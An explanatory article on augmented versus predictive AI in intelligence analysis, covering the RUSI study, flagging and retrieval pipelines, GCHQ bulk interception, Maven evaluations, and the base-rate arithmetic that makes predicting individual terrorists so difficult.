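# Augmented versus predictive AI in intelligence analysis

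## What is the difference between augmented and predictive intelligence?

In intelligence agencies, augmented intelligence means AI that collates material from many sources and flags items for a human analyst, who makes the judgement. Predictive intelligence is a looser term for systems that estimate what will happen next, such as what a person will do or whether a coup will occur. In this field, "intelligence" can mean either the capacity to think or the information that a secret service gathers and interprets for its government. In *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020), a study for the London defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva argued for augmentation and against using machines to predict what individuals will do. The choice affects whom a security service watches and whether the reports ministers read rest on an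 analyst's judgement or a system's prediction.

### From raw data to assessment

An intelligence analyst turns raw material (intercepted calls, satellite images, agents' reports, newspapers) into a judgement that somebody can act on. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes a cycle of six steps. A decision-maker sets priorities, and the agency plans its collection and gathers data accordingly. Processing then extracts usable information, for instance by labelling images or translating documents. In the analysis step, the analyst asks how this information bears on the priorities and combines it with what the agency already holds. The agency sends the finished product to its customers, and their feedback resets the priorities.

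Prediction is already part of intelligence analysis. The UK government's definition of the work, which Blanchard and Taddeo quote, includes characterising "the known and the future actions" of situations and entities. An agency that refuses to buy a predictive machine therefore leaves prediction to people, who also get it wrong. Lord Butler's 2004 review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction examined, among other things, how British assessments of Iraq had gone wrong. In response, the UK government set up the team behind *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, which lists five technical skills for analysts, including understanding the decision that a customer faces.

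Agencies are turning to AI mostly because of the volume of data and cases they handle. Babuta and colleagues call information overload perhaps the greatest technical challenge facing the British agencies. *The AIM Initiative*, the AI strategy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the United States' intelligence agencies, describes the same problem. It repeats an estimate by the head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery that, at the accelerating pace of collection, the agency would need more than 8 million imagery analysts by 2037 to process everything. The figure is an extrapolation meant to illustrate the scale of the problem. Caseloads have also grown. Reuters (2025) reported a 35 per cent increase in the number of people whom MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was investigating over threats from foreign states, and Paton Walsh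 (2025), for CNN, quoted its director general on "near-record volumes of investigations".

Faster reading solves only some of the agencies' difficulties. The RUSI study cites a 2015 review by the lawyer David Anderson, who also blamed encryption, the scattering of communications across many service providers and the trouble of working out who sent what. A program that sorts a million messages does little for an analyst who needs one that nobody can decrypt. In an interview that the study quotes, Sir Andrew Parker, then the outgoing head of MI5, said he wanted AI to make sense of "the data lives of thousands of people" in near real time, but that data would never tell MI5 what was going on in their heads.

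### What the RUSI study did and concluded

GCHQ, the British agency responsible for intercepting communications, commissioned the study. Babuta and colleagues drew mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people across the UK national security community. They also consulted police forces, companies, academics, lawyers and civil society groups, and reviewed some of the literature. They warn that they cannot always give a source for a finding, and that they left out or sanitised some content in consultation with their project partners. They say these changes did not influence the conclusions, but readers cannot check this. The study is good evidence of what informed practitioners thought in 2020, but much weaker evidence of how well any given system works, because the researchers did not test one.

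Besides office automation and cyber defence, the study describes three kinds of AI-assisted analysis:

- **Cognitive automation** takes over sensory work that people used to do. Such systems transcribe speech, translate it, identify speakers, match faces and cut long videos down to the frames that matter.
- **Filtering, flagging and triage** sorts data that an agency has collected in bulk, so that analysts see the items most likely to be relevant.
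- **Behavioural analytics** applies algorithms to data about individuals, to draw inferences about them or predict their behaviour. Agencies could hypothetically use it to detect disloyal staff, to anticipate threats to public figures, to find people who might agree to become informants, or to predict terrorist activity before it occurs.

All of these fall under the study's heading of "augmented intelligence analysis", so behavioural analytics can be either augmentation or prediction. Babuta and colleagues draw a "crucial distinction" between using AI to find content that a human should look at and using it to detect or "predict" suspicious activity. They conclude that building systems to make predictions about individuals, such as counterterrorism risk assessments, is "neither feasible nor desirable".

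The RUSI team questions whether predicting terrorist violence is feasible, because it is rare, which leaves few past cases for a statistical model to learn from, and those cases vary too much to give a consistent profile of a terrorist. They also question whether it is desirable, because they worry that a model will discard context that matters in only one case and that an error may lead directly to action against somebody. In a short account of the project on the website about:intel, the team dismissed "predictive intelligence" as a buzzword and wanted AI to offer suggestions and queries for experienced people to review.

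The agencies had not obviously drawn the same distinction. After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and the police proposed to make far more use of data. Anderson, whom the RUSI study quotes at some length, reviewed their progress in 2019 and concluded that "Behavioural analytics is here to stay". He thought the techniques might find suspects who would otherwise not have come to the authorities' attention, and gave attempts to obtain firearms as an example of an indicator. This is compatible with RUSI's position if such an indicator is treated as flagging a fact (this man tried to buy a gun) and not as a forecast about the man. But the difference is small, because whoever chooses which facts raise an alert has already taken a view of what dangerous people do.

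The study also reflects when it was written. Its example of rapid progress in language technology is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, and it puts human-level general AI "many decades away". It maintains that none of the uses it identifies could replace human judgement, but it does not examine machine forecasting of political or military events, or machine drafting of whole assessments, as separate questions, and its conclusion about predicting individuals does not settle either one.

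### Where the term comes from

The idea behind augmented intelligence goes back to the early days of computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became a computing pioneer, proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results while computers did the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself, but an intelligence analyst would probably recognise the pattern. Licklider was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he reckoned that the period of joint work might last 10 years or 500.

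Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart supplied the vocabulary in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined his subject as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", and included diplomats among the people who might benefit. His example was an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk" that draws the building from any angle, keeps the lists, and predicts that a window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Augmentation could therefore include forecasts from the beginning, as long as the architect decided what to do about the window.

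Intelligence officers had similar ideas. Joseph Becker, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 1960, called computers "extensions of human skills". He also described how a machine might match incoming cables against a "profile" of words for each analyst, which is essentially flagging. In *We Have Been Here Before* (2026), Kenneth Malphurs, a CIA analyst writing in a personal capacity, had an AI system rewrite Becker's article with "AI" in place of "computer". Much of it still applied, especially the passages on training and reorganisation. Becker had also remarked that the machine does not think but runs through a predetermined set of operations. Malphurs observes that this was a description in 1960 but now reads as one side of an argument.

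Augmentation entered official American policy in January 2019, when the intelligence community released a strategy titled "Augmenting Intelligence using Machines", as C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019) reported. ODNI defines augmentation as the use of information technology to augment human intelligence in some task, "designed with humans as central", and contrasts it with autonomous systems that aim to replace human activity. Yet the strategy also allows for "fully automating well-defined processes" and lists predictive analytics among the branches of AI. It therefore covers more than its title suggests, and an American official who talks of augmentation may mean tools that RUSI would warn against.

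The RUSI study supports the idea by quoting a passage by Paula Kift of the American software company Palantir. Kift argued on about:intel in October 2019 that "AI is overrated". In Kift's account, computers find correlations without understanding them, but they can help analysts ask the right questions by presenting data intelligibly and flagging the correlations that deserve an expert's attention. Unlike Licklider, Kift did not see this arrangement as temporary and argued that analysts should remain human for both practical and normative reasons.

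Palantir sells such tools, and the article describes a feature of the company's software that lets oversight teams see how analysts use it. Elsewhere the company's marketing gives the machine a larger role. In an undated white paper, Krishnaswamy, its chief architect, advertises "real-time, AI-driven decision-making" for commercial and government customers. A commercial interest does not make Kift's argument wrong, but a vendor's definition of augmentation is no evidence that analysts who use its product still make the judgements themselves. The term "augmented intelligence" also has public-relations value for agencies. Cressida Dick, then head of London's Metropolitan Police, told a RUSI audience in February 2020 that she preferred it to "artificial intelligence", in part because technology on those terms felt closer to what the public would "expect and accept".

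### Four kinds of output

Because these labels are so loose, it is safer to ask what a system gives its user. The four relevant outputs are flagged material, a score on a person, a forecast of an event and a written assessment. To see how they differ, suppose a woman calls a counterterrorism hotline to report that a former colleague has been talking about making people pay and keeps drums of chemicals in his garage.

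A search system goes through an agency's records and shows an analyst three items about a man: a closed file from four years ago under another spelling of his name, a record of a chemical purchase, and a post on a foreign-language forum with a machine translation. The file shows that he is a former subject of interest (someone a security service has investigated). The system flags each item only for the analyst to look at, and does not predict what the man will do. The analyst may find an innocent explanation, for example that he bought the chemicals for his job cleaning swimming pools.

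Another system compares the man's record with those of past attackers and of people who never attacked anyone, and gives him a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is individual-level prediction. A score ranks cases by how strongly they resemble the thing sought. It is not necessarily a probability, so 0.81 may not mean an 81 per cent chance of an attack. Somebody must choose the threshold at which the system raises an alert. If the threshold is 0.7, the man goes onto a priority list.

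If the pool cleaner had a temper but was never planning an attack, he is a false positive, meaning the system flagged him although he lacks the trait it is meant to detect. A real attacker who scored 0.4 and raised no alert would be a false negative. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent people. How bad this tradeoff is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait. Very few people reported to a hotline are preparing an attack, and when the base rate is that low, even an accurate system can flag mostly innocent people.

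A forecasting system estimates how likely an event is, without naming a suspect. Asked for the probability of a terrorist attack on a crowded place in the city before the end of June, it returns 3 per cent. The hotline call might change that figure slightly. The forecast is useful to the official who allocates police patrols but almost useless to the analyst who must decide whether to watch this man. It is easier to check than the score, because after June it is known whether an attack happened, and the results of many such questions show how good the forecaster is. The service may be unable to check the score if it acts on it, because once police arrest the man, nobody learns whether he would have carried out an attack.

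Finally, a language model drafts a two-page assessment from everything above. Its conclusion is that the man probably intends violence but probably lacks the skill to build a device, and that the agency should keep him under review. This output includes judgments about how to weigh the evidence, whether to use the word "probably" and what to leave out. The draft may contain factual errors, faulty inferences or omissions, and there is no single threshold to adjust to correct them.

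Writers do group these together. Blanchard and Taddeo, for example, discuss predictions about "certain events and individuals" under the single heading of behavioural analytics, and report that commentators are generally pessimistic about predicting events below the level of whole populations. That pessimism may be justified for the man with the chemicals, but it does not follow that the question about June is hopeless too, since that forecast concerns a whole city and does not require knowing which of its residents is dangerous.

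### Who decides

The type of output a machine produces does not determine who makes the decision. Any of the four outputs, including flags, scores and drafts, can inform a person's decision or, in practice, replace it, as the hotline case shows.

| Output | A person decides if | The machine in effect decides if |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged material | the analyst can dismiss a flag and also searches what the system passed over | nobody ever looks at unflagged material |
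| Score on a person | an investigator weighs the score against the file and may overrule it | any score above the threshold starts surveillance |
| Forecast of an event | an official compares the figure with other estimates before moving patrols | patrol rosters follow the figure automatically |
| Written assessment | an analyst checks the sources and rewrites the conclusions | an analyst signs the draft without checking it |

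RUSI therefore makes two separate recommendations. Agencies should not build systems that predict individuals, and they should keep a human in charge of whatever they do build. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A service could follow the first recommendation by buying only flagging tools and still lose control of its decisions because of what those tools leave out. Babuta and colleagues recognise part of this danger, cautioning that a system may screen out facts vital to one case because they were not statistically significant in past data.

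The study also warns that operators may "defer" to an algorithm at the expense of their own professional judgement, making the resulting decision "a de facto automated one". It recommends treating the output as one more source of information and displaying its margins of error in a form that a non-technical user can interpret. Weighing the output this way is demanding for an analyst who sees the number 0.81 on the screen and has forty more calls waiting.

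## How do systems that collate and flag material work, and what do they gain?

A flagging system is a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before. Finding the old file, the purchase record and the forum post in the hotline case takes several steps, and an early mistake can hide an item from the analyst.

### From recording to ranked list

The first step is to turn everything into searchable text. A speech recognition program transcribes the woman's call, and a translation program produces an English version of the forum post. Babuta and colleagues expected automatic transcription to greatly reduce the staff needed to process audio such as intercepted calls, and speaker identification to make large stores of recordings easier to search. Transcription and translation programs both make mistakes that look just like correct output. If the caller says "Petersen" and the transcript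 reads "Patterson", a search for "Petersen" will miss the call.

A recognition program then identifies what each item mentions or shows. In a transcript, it labels "Petersen" as a person and "chlorine" as a substance. In a photograph, it draws a box around each drum and attaches a label with a confidence score. These labels let analysts search for documents about a person called Rose without sorting through mentions of the flower.

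Working out which records refer to the same person, which engineers call entity resolution or record linkage, is harder. Suppose the purchase record gives the buyer's name and date of birth, and the agency holds a million files, exactly one of which is his. Before any comparison, the odds that a given file is his are about one to a million. For each field, the program calculates how much more often two records agree when they belong to the same person than when they do not. If dates of birth agree in 95 per cent of true pairs and in 1 in 20,000 false ones, a shared date of birth multiplies the odds by 0.95 × 20,000 = 19,000. The odds are now about 0.019 to 1, a probability of under 2 per cent. If a near match between surnames, such as Petersen and Pedersen, is 1,600 times more common among true pairs, the odds rise to about 30 to 1, or 97 per cent. These figures are invented, but the standard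 method works this way. It assumes that the fields are independent, which fails badly for twins, who usually share a surname as well as a date of birth.

Once the program has joined the records, it can draw a network in which people, phones, addresses and bank accounts are points, and calls, payments and shared homes are the lines between them. The analyst may see that Petersen rang a number that also appears in another investigation. The line looks the same whether the number belongs to an extremist or to a wholesaler of pool chemicals with four hundred customers. Any wrong match from the previous step does more damage here, because the network then shows two people's contacts as belonging to one man.

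Filtering and ranking come last. A filter applies a yes-or-no rule, such as keeping only messages from the past month. A ranking program then scores each remaining item for likely relevance and sorts the list by score. The analyst sees the top of the list, typically with a date, a sender and a few words from each item, and chooses what to open.

### Bulk interception at GCHQ

The fullest public account of such a chain in an intelligence agency concerns GCHQ's bulk interception, which collects large quantities of communications from international links, mainly to find threats abroad. *Investigatory Powers Bill* (Anderson, 2016), a review of the case for the agencies' bulk powers, divides the process into collection, filtering and selection for examination. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) described it at greater length, but the published version of its report omits almost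 all the figures for volume.

Collection starts with a choice of bearers, the separate channels within a fibre-optic cable. About 100,000 bearers made up the core of the internet at the time. GCHQ could reach only a small percentage of them, and at any one time it used a fraction of those, chosen for the likely intelligence value of their traffic. It did not collect messages that travelled only over other bearers.

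Filtering discards the traffic least likely to be useful. GCHQ had two main processes for this. In the first, a computer compared passing traffic with a list of simple selectors, which are identifiers such as a particular target's phone number or email address, and discarded everything that didn't match. The second process looked for combinations of three or four criteria and ran on far fewer bearers. Its selection rules removed most of the traffic before any detailed search began.

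To select material, GCHQ's computers ran complex searches over what remained. The Intelligence and Security Committee noted that combining several criteria considerably reduces the odds of a false positive. Combining them also makes a relevant message more likely to fail one of the tests. The results appeared as an index, which the committee compared to a page of search engine results. Analysts opened only the items that looked most relevant and could not examine anything outside the index. Even messages that matched a known target's selector usually went unread because GCHQ did not have the staff to look at them all, which the committee called "striking".

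People chose the bearers and the targets at the start of this process, and decided at the end which items to open. The published passages describe matching against lists and rules, and don't mention machine learning. Babuta and colleagues argued that AI could improve the screening by finding connections within and between bulk datasets more efficiently than people can. The committee was also surprised to learn that the main value of bulk interception to GCHQ lay less in what people wrote than in the information attached to their messages, such as who contacted whom and when. AI might help most with this information, because programs use it to build networks of links.

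The public cannot tell how well the filters worked. GCHQ gave the committee case studies of the system's value, but the committee said it could not publish them, even in redacted form, without serious risk to GCHQ's capabilities. The committee's chapter on the subject gives no figure for how much relevant material the filters missed.

### What a language model changes

Keyword searches fail when a document and a query use different words for the same thing. Retrieval with a language model avoids this problem by comparing meanings, and the model then writes an answer based on the retrieved passages. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such a system for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force, who must identify radars and other electronic equipment by comparing photographs with a technical manual. The system runs offline, and the researchers published its settings.

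First, the program cuts the manual into passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and lets neighbouring passages overlap by 128 tokens so that it does not separate a table or paragraph from its context. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. When an analyst types a question, the program turns that into a vector as well. It then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p* by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

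similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

A value of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and a value near 0 suggests that they have little in common. A second model then processes the question together with each of the twenty closest passages and scores the match again. This takes longer for each passage but picks up finer differences in wording. The program drops passages that score below 0.1 and sends at most five to the language model, which writes the answer and cites the source.

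The analyst now gets a few sentences of prose instead of a list. This saves reading but leaves out the passage ranked sixth, which a list would have shown. The model may also hallucinate, stating something that none of the five passages supports. Analysts can catch some of these errors by following the citations, but the citations don't reveal relevant passages that were left out. If the decisive passage ranked 21st in the first search, the later steps cannot recover it.

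Some newer systems let the model control the search. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) treats these agentic systems as a separate category. In them, a language model repeatedly selects a tool, runs a query, processes the result and chooses the next step. A person still sets the task, but the model writes the queries, so it affects which items enter the list as well as their order.

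### What a stricter threshold costs

Engineers describe the quality of a filter with two numbers:

precision = relevant items flagged / all items flagged

recall = relevant items flagged / all relevant items

Precision is also called positive predictive value, the more common term in medicine and risk assessment. Low precision wastes analysts' time on false positives, and low recall means they never see much of the material they need.

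In a hypothetical example, a unit receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are relevant, and an analyst needs one minute to read each message. A ranking program scores every message from 0 to 1. The table compares the results of reading everything with the results at two different score thresholds.

| Setting | Messages to read | Relevant messages found | Precision | Recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
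| Read everything | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100% | 166 h 40 min |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 90% | 16 h 40 min |
| Threshold 0.7 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% | 3 h 20 min |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 saves 13 hours and 20 minutes of reading a day but misses another 30 relevant messages. This is a good trade-off if those messages repeat what the unit already knows, but a terrible one if any of them is the only trace of a planned attack. The table does not distinguish between these cases.

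A supplier could easily make a filter look good by reporting only precision and hours saved. In the example, both measures favour the stricter setting, at which the program is more than three times as precise and analysts finish in a fifth of the time. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a program that flagged nothing would classify 9,900 of the 10,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 99 per cent.

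### What evaluations have measured

The best-known claims of efficiency concern the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines data streams and intelligence for American commanders and speeds up the selection of targets. *Building the Tech Coalition*, published in 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that CSET found the corps had matched the performance of the Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group, says 20 soldiers do this work with Maven.

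The claimed hundredfold saving in staff comes from comparing an exercise with a war, and sensors, networks and computers had all improved in the two decades between them. The comparison also measures output per person, not whether the targets were the right ones. According to figures in circulation in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts, and its success rate dropped outside the desert terrain that dominated its training data.

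Maven has since been used in a war, and the newer figures are larger. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief on 13,000 targets in 38 days, and another official on growth from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

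Most of these claims come from officials with programmes to defend, one of whom used the same event to argue for a new fund for secure data centres. The figures suggest that commanders find the system useful and that it speeds up their work. But a filter with low precision would also produce many targets, so the total of 13,000 does not show what share Maven identified correctly. Nor do the figures show how many valid targets it missed.

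The Brazilian pilot was tiny, but its design is public. Dantas and colleagues gave four experienced image analysts ten multiple-choice questions on the basics in the manual, which they could consult. Three analysts scored 10 and one scored 8, for an average of 9.5, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The system, running on a workstation with a laptop graphics card, scored 8 on the same questions in 7.1 minutes. The researchers describe this as matching the human score, but it matches only the lowest of the four.

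The system also saves less time when it has to justify its answers, which the researchers consider essential for auditing. It took 7.1 minutes when it returned only the letter of each answer, and 20.3 minutes when it also gave reasons. The analyst who scored 8 took 15 minutes. A smaller model finished the test in half a minute and got 7 right, but only 5 when it had to give reasons.

The pilot could not measure how much the system helps analysts, because nobody in it worked with the system. The analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7. The researchers plan to repeat the task with the AI available. The pilot probably understates what the technology can do, since the main model, Qwen 2.5, dates from 2024 and is small by current standards. However, an agency that is not allowed to send classified images over outside networks can use only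 models that it can run itself, and a unit in the field may have little more than a laptop.

Some of the literature does not try to measure gains. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot how armed forces might use language models and then assessed its answers. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well, but gave different suggestions on different days for no apparent reason. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it cannot be used to estimate how many hours an agency would save.

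In July 2026, Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies on the use of AI for cyber investigations and open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence from publicly or commercially available material, and concluded that demonstrations had far outpaced evaluation. More than twenty of the studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured it end to end in an open-source intelligence system. The rate was 4 per cent, under conditions the reviewers call favourable and non-reproducible. They found no common benchmark for comparing systems. Researchers had tested agentic systems only under benign conditions, although others had already shown how an adversary can plant false information in a network of links.

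The design of a test can also determine its result. In one test that the reviewers discuss, GPT-4o answered 91.25 per cent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72.24 per cent. Another test followed the working day of real threat analysts, so the models had to sort incoming material, search for context and draft a report. None of them described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and the newest might well do better on the second test.

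Palmieri and colleagues recommend that language models help with collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. This is close to RUSI's position, but they want supervision mainly because hardly anyone has measured how reliable these systems are. Good measurements could weaken the case for supervision as easily as strengthen it. Experts also chose the studies for the review, and Palmieri and colleagues concede that another team might assemble a somewhat different set.

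### When ranking is itself a prediction

A relevance score is a program's estimate of whether an analyst would find an item useful, made before any analyst has seen it. In that sense, every ranked list is a set of predictions about documents. A program that ranks messages by their likely connection to terrorism also ranks, in effect, the people who sent them. If so, the distinction that Babuta and colleagues draw between finding content for a human and predicting suspicious activity is less clear than it looks.

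The distinction between flagging and predicting can also weaken over time. The RUSI study describes a video tool that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has been developing for the US military. The tool is meant to alert operators to significant events, such as somebody planting an explosive device on a road. The institute's long-term aim was to recognise "patterns of life" across many videos and predict future activities.

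A false positive does less harm when a system flags messages than when it scores people, provided that analysts check what they open. A wrongly flagged message wastes a minute of an analyst's time, while a wrong score on a person may put someone innocent under surveillance. This defence of flagging does not extend to relevant messages that the system fails to flag, because analysts never see them and so cannot correct the error.

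The RUSI team warned that a system may screen out context that matters in only one case, and that reliance on historic data may reveal only threats that resemble earlier ones. A ranking program that learns from its users can make this worse. Analysts open the items at the top of the list, so only those items can be marked useful, and the program learns to put more of the same at the top. The Brazilian system has a modest version of this loop. When a user rejects an answer and leaves a comment, the comment becomes a rule for later answers. In testing, one comment made the system present its target descriptions as numbered lists, which is harmless, but a comment about which details to leave out would also apply to later answers.

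Still, analysts rarely read everything when no machine ranks the material for them. GCHQ's staff left most messages unread even when they matched a known target. An analyst who picks items by instinct is also predicting what will matter, but leaves no score that anyone can check. Babuta and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning can expose biases that would otherwise go unnoticed. An agency needs to know which method misses more, and whether the two miss the same things.

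The RUSI study recommends testing tools in live operations and re-evaluating precision and recall throughout a system's life. Precision is easy to monitor because analysts read the flagged items anyway. To estimate recall, someone has to check what the system rejected, most obviously by reading a random sample.

In the example above, the stricter threshold leaves 9,800 messages unread, 40 of which are relevant. A random sample of 500 would contain two of the 40 on average, and would have about a 12 per cent chance of containing none. Reading the sample would take more than eight hours, well over half the time the stricter setting saves in a day, although a unit would not need to do this daily. A filter that misses fewer relevant messages is harder to audit, because a sample is less likely to include any of them. At the looser threshold, only 10 of the 9,000 unread messages are relevant, and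 a sample of 500 would more likely than not miss them all.

Sampling can show an agency roughly how much it misses, but it will seldom recover a single important message that is unusual, which has about a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. Checking items just below the threshold would find more near misses, but an unfamiliar threat may score close to zero. An agency can also insert test messages that describe unusual plots and count how many reach an analyst, but their writers can only include the kinds of plot they have thought of.

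Bulk interception presents a further obstacle to sampling discarded material. GCHQ's system deleted traffic that matched no selector, and analysts could not examine anything outside the index. Those limits protect the privacy of people of no interest to the agency. To sample the discarded traffic, GCHQ would have to keep some of it for longer and let somebody read it, and nearly all of it would come from people the filter was right to ignore.

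## Why is it so hard to predict which individuals will turn to violence?

So few people commit terrorist attacks that even a very accurate system for identifying future attackers would mostly flag innocent people. Future attackers are far rarer than the relevant messages in the earlier filtering example. Because they are so rare, a model also has few past cases to learn from. An attacker may also try to avoid whatever the model looks for.

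### The arithmetic of rare attackers

To judge how far to trust a flag on a person, a service needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who will attack. Three numbers determine it. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the people screened who will attack. The detection rate, *d*, also called recall, is the share of future attackers whom the system flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of non-attackers whom it flags.

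Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects these numbers. The probability that a person is an attacker and also gets flagged is P(flag | attacker) × P(attacker), where the bar means "given". It is equally P(attacker | flag) × P(flag). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by P(flag) gives:

P(attacker | flag) = P(flag | attacker) × P(attacker) / P(flag)

A flag may fall on an attacker, which has probability *db*, or on somebody else, which has probability *f*(1 − *b*). P(flag) is the sum of the two, so:

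positive predictive value = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

To take invented figures, suppose a government screens 10 million people, of whom 100 will carry out an attack. Its system detects 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 99 attackers and 99,999 other people, so only about one in 1,000 of those flagged would be an attacker.

Better detection would hardly help, since catching every attacker would add just one correct flag. The false positive rate has to fall. For half of the flags to be right, false flags must be no more numerous than true ones, which means that:

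*f* = *db* / (1 − *b*) = 0.99 × 0.00001 / 0.99999 ≈ 0.0000099

The system could then flag no more than about one innocent person in 100,000, roughly a thousandth of the 1 per cent rate in the example, without missing more attackers. This accuracy would also be hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need to run the system on about 300,000 harmless people without a single false flag.

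Now suppose a service screens only 3,000 people whom it already suspects, which is about the number of live subjects of interest given in *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take* (Anderson, 2019). The other figures are again invented. Suppose 30 of the suspects will attack, and the system is much worse than the previous one, detecting 80 per cent of attackers and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the other suspects.

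| | Whole population | Existing suspects |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 10,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Future attackers | 100 | 30 |
| Attackers flagged | 99 | 24 |
| Attackers missed | 1 | 6 |
| Other people flagged | 99,999 | about 148 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.1% | 14% |

About one flag in seven is now correct. The worse system's flags are about 140 times more likely to be correct because attackers are a thousand times more common among the suspects. But 30 attackers among 3,000 suspects is probably an overestimate. If there were only three, the system would flag about 152 people, including two or three attackers, and fewer than 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

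Unflagged suspects are less likely to attack than the average suspect, but a service that dropped all of them would drop the six missed attackers.

### Too few attackers, and too varied

These calculations assume a detection rate and a false positive rate, but to achieve those rates, a model needs past cases to learn from. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, compared terrorism with commercial problems that companies had modeled successfully. Retailers can study millions of customers, and models of card fraud draw on many thousands of known frauds a year. Major terrorist incidents occur only once or twice every few years, and each differs from the last in planning and execution.

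With so few cases, coincidences look like patterns. If a researcher compared 125 attackers with the general public on 1,000 traits that have nothing to do with violence, about 50 would still appear statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

There is no consistent terrorist profile, according to Babuta and colleagues, who relied on Paul Gill's book *Lone-Actor Terrorists* (2015). Attackers' backgrounds, behaviour and motives vary widely, as do the events that finally prompt an attack.

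Several profiles might work even if a single profile does not. *Risk of What and Why?*, a 2024 study of about 500 counterterrorism case files, found ten clusters of linked risk factors and different patterns for different kinds of extremist behaviour. One pattern resembled that of ordinary violent offenders, with anger, threats and a range of other offences. But everyone in the files had already caused concern, so the study cannot show how many harmless people fit the same clusters. Dividing attackers into types also leaves fewer past cases of each. The researchers present their results as support for structured professional judgement, in which a trained assessor works through a fixed list of factors but reaches their own conclusion.

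### Risk factors that nobody has validated

In *The Individual Risk Assessment of Terrorism*, Monahan (2012) found little evidence that any individual risk factor for terrorism had more than trivial validity. Monahan, a psychologist known for his work on assessing the risk of violence in general, considered terrorism harder to explain than other violence (UVA Today, 2011).

He thought the most promising candidate risk factors were ideologies, affiliations, grievances and "moral" emotions. A later chapter with the same main title, *The Individual Risk Assessment of Terrorism*, added identities to the list and warned that the factors for lone attackers may differ greatly from those for group members. *Assessing Risk for Terrorism Involvement* likewise found no robust empirical foundation for such assessments and questioned simply tallying risk factors.

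Some traits seem to be more common among attackers. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 members of the public about indicators that researchers had recorded in 125 lone-actor terrorists, and found several significant differences between the groups.

But a significant difference can be of little practical use. Suppose that 40 per cent of attackers and 4 per cent of other people have a bitter grievance against some public body. Learning that a man has such a grievance multiplies the odds that he is an attacker by ten, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. It would take five independent indicators of this strength to bring the odds to about even. Real indicators are rarely independent. A man with a grievance is also more likely to make threats, for example, so five real indicators together would raise the odds by much less.

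The natural way to validate a risk tool is to score people and wait to see who attacks. Monahan thought it highly unlikely that anyone could do this for terrorism. If one in 1,000 of the people scored goes on to attack, researchers would have to follow about 50,000 people to observe 50 attacks. The police would also have to leave the highest scorers alone in the meantime.

He suggested comparing known terrorists with other people from the same populations. This can show how often a tool flags each group, but not the base rate, because the researchers choose how many terrorists to include. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review from December 2025, ranks studies that follow people forward in time as the strongest evidence and those that compile public information about known extremists as the weakest.

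### Attackers who adapt

Even a model that fitted past attackers well might miss the next one. The men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 made their own explosives. Khaled Masood, who attacked Westminster Bridge in March 2017, used a hired car and knives. A model trained on the bombers' case to flag purchases of chemicals would not have flagged him.

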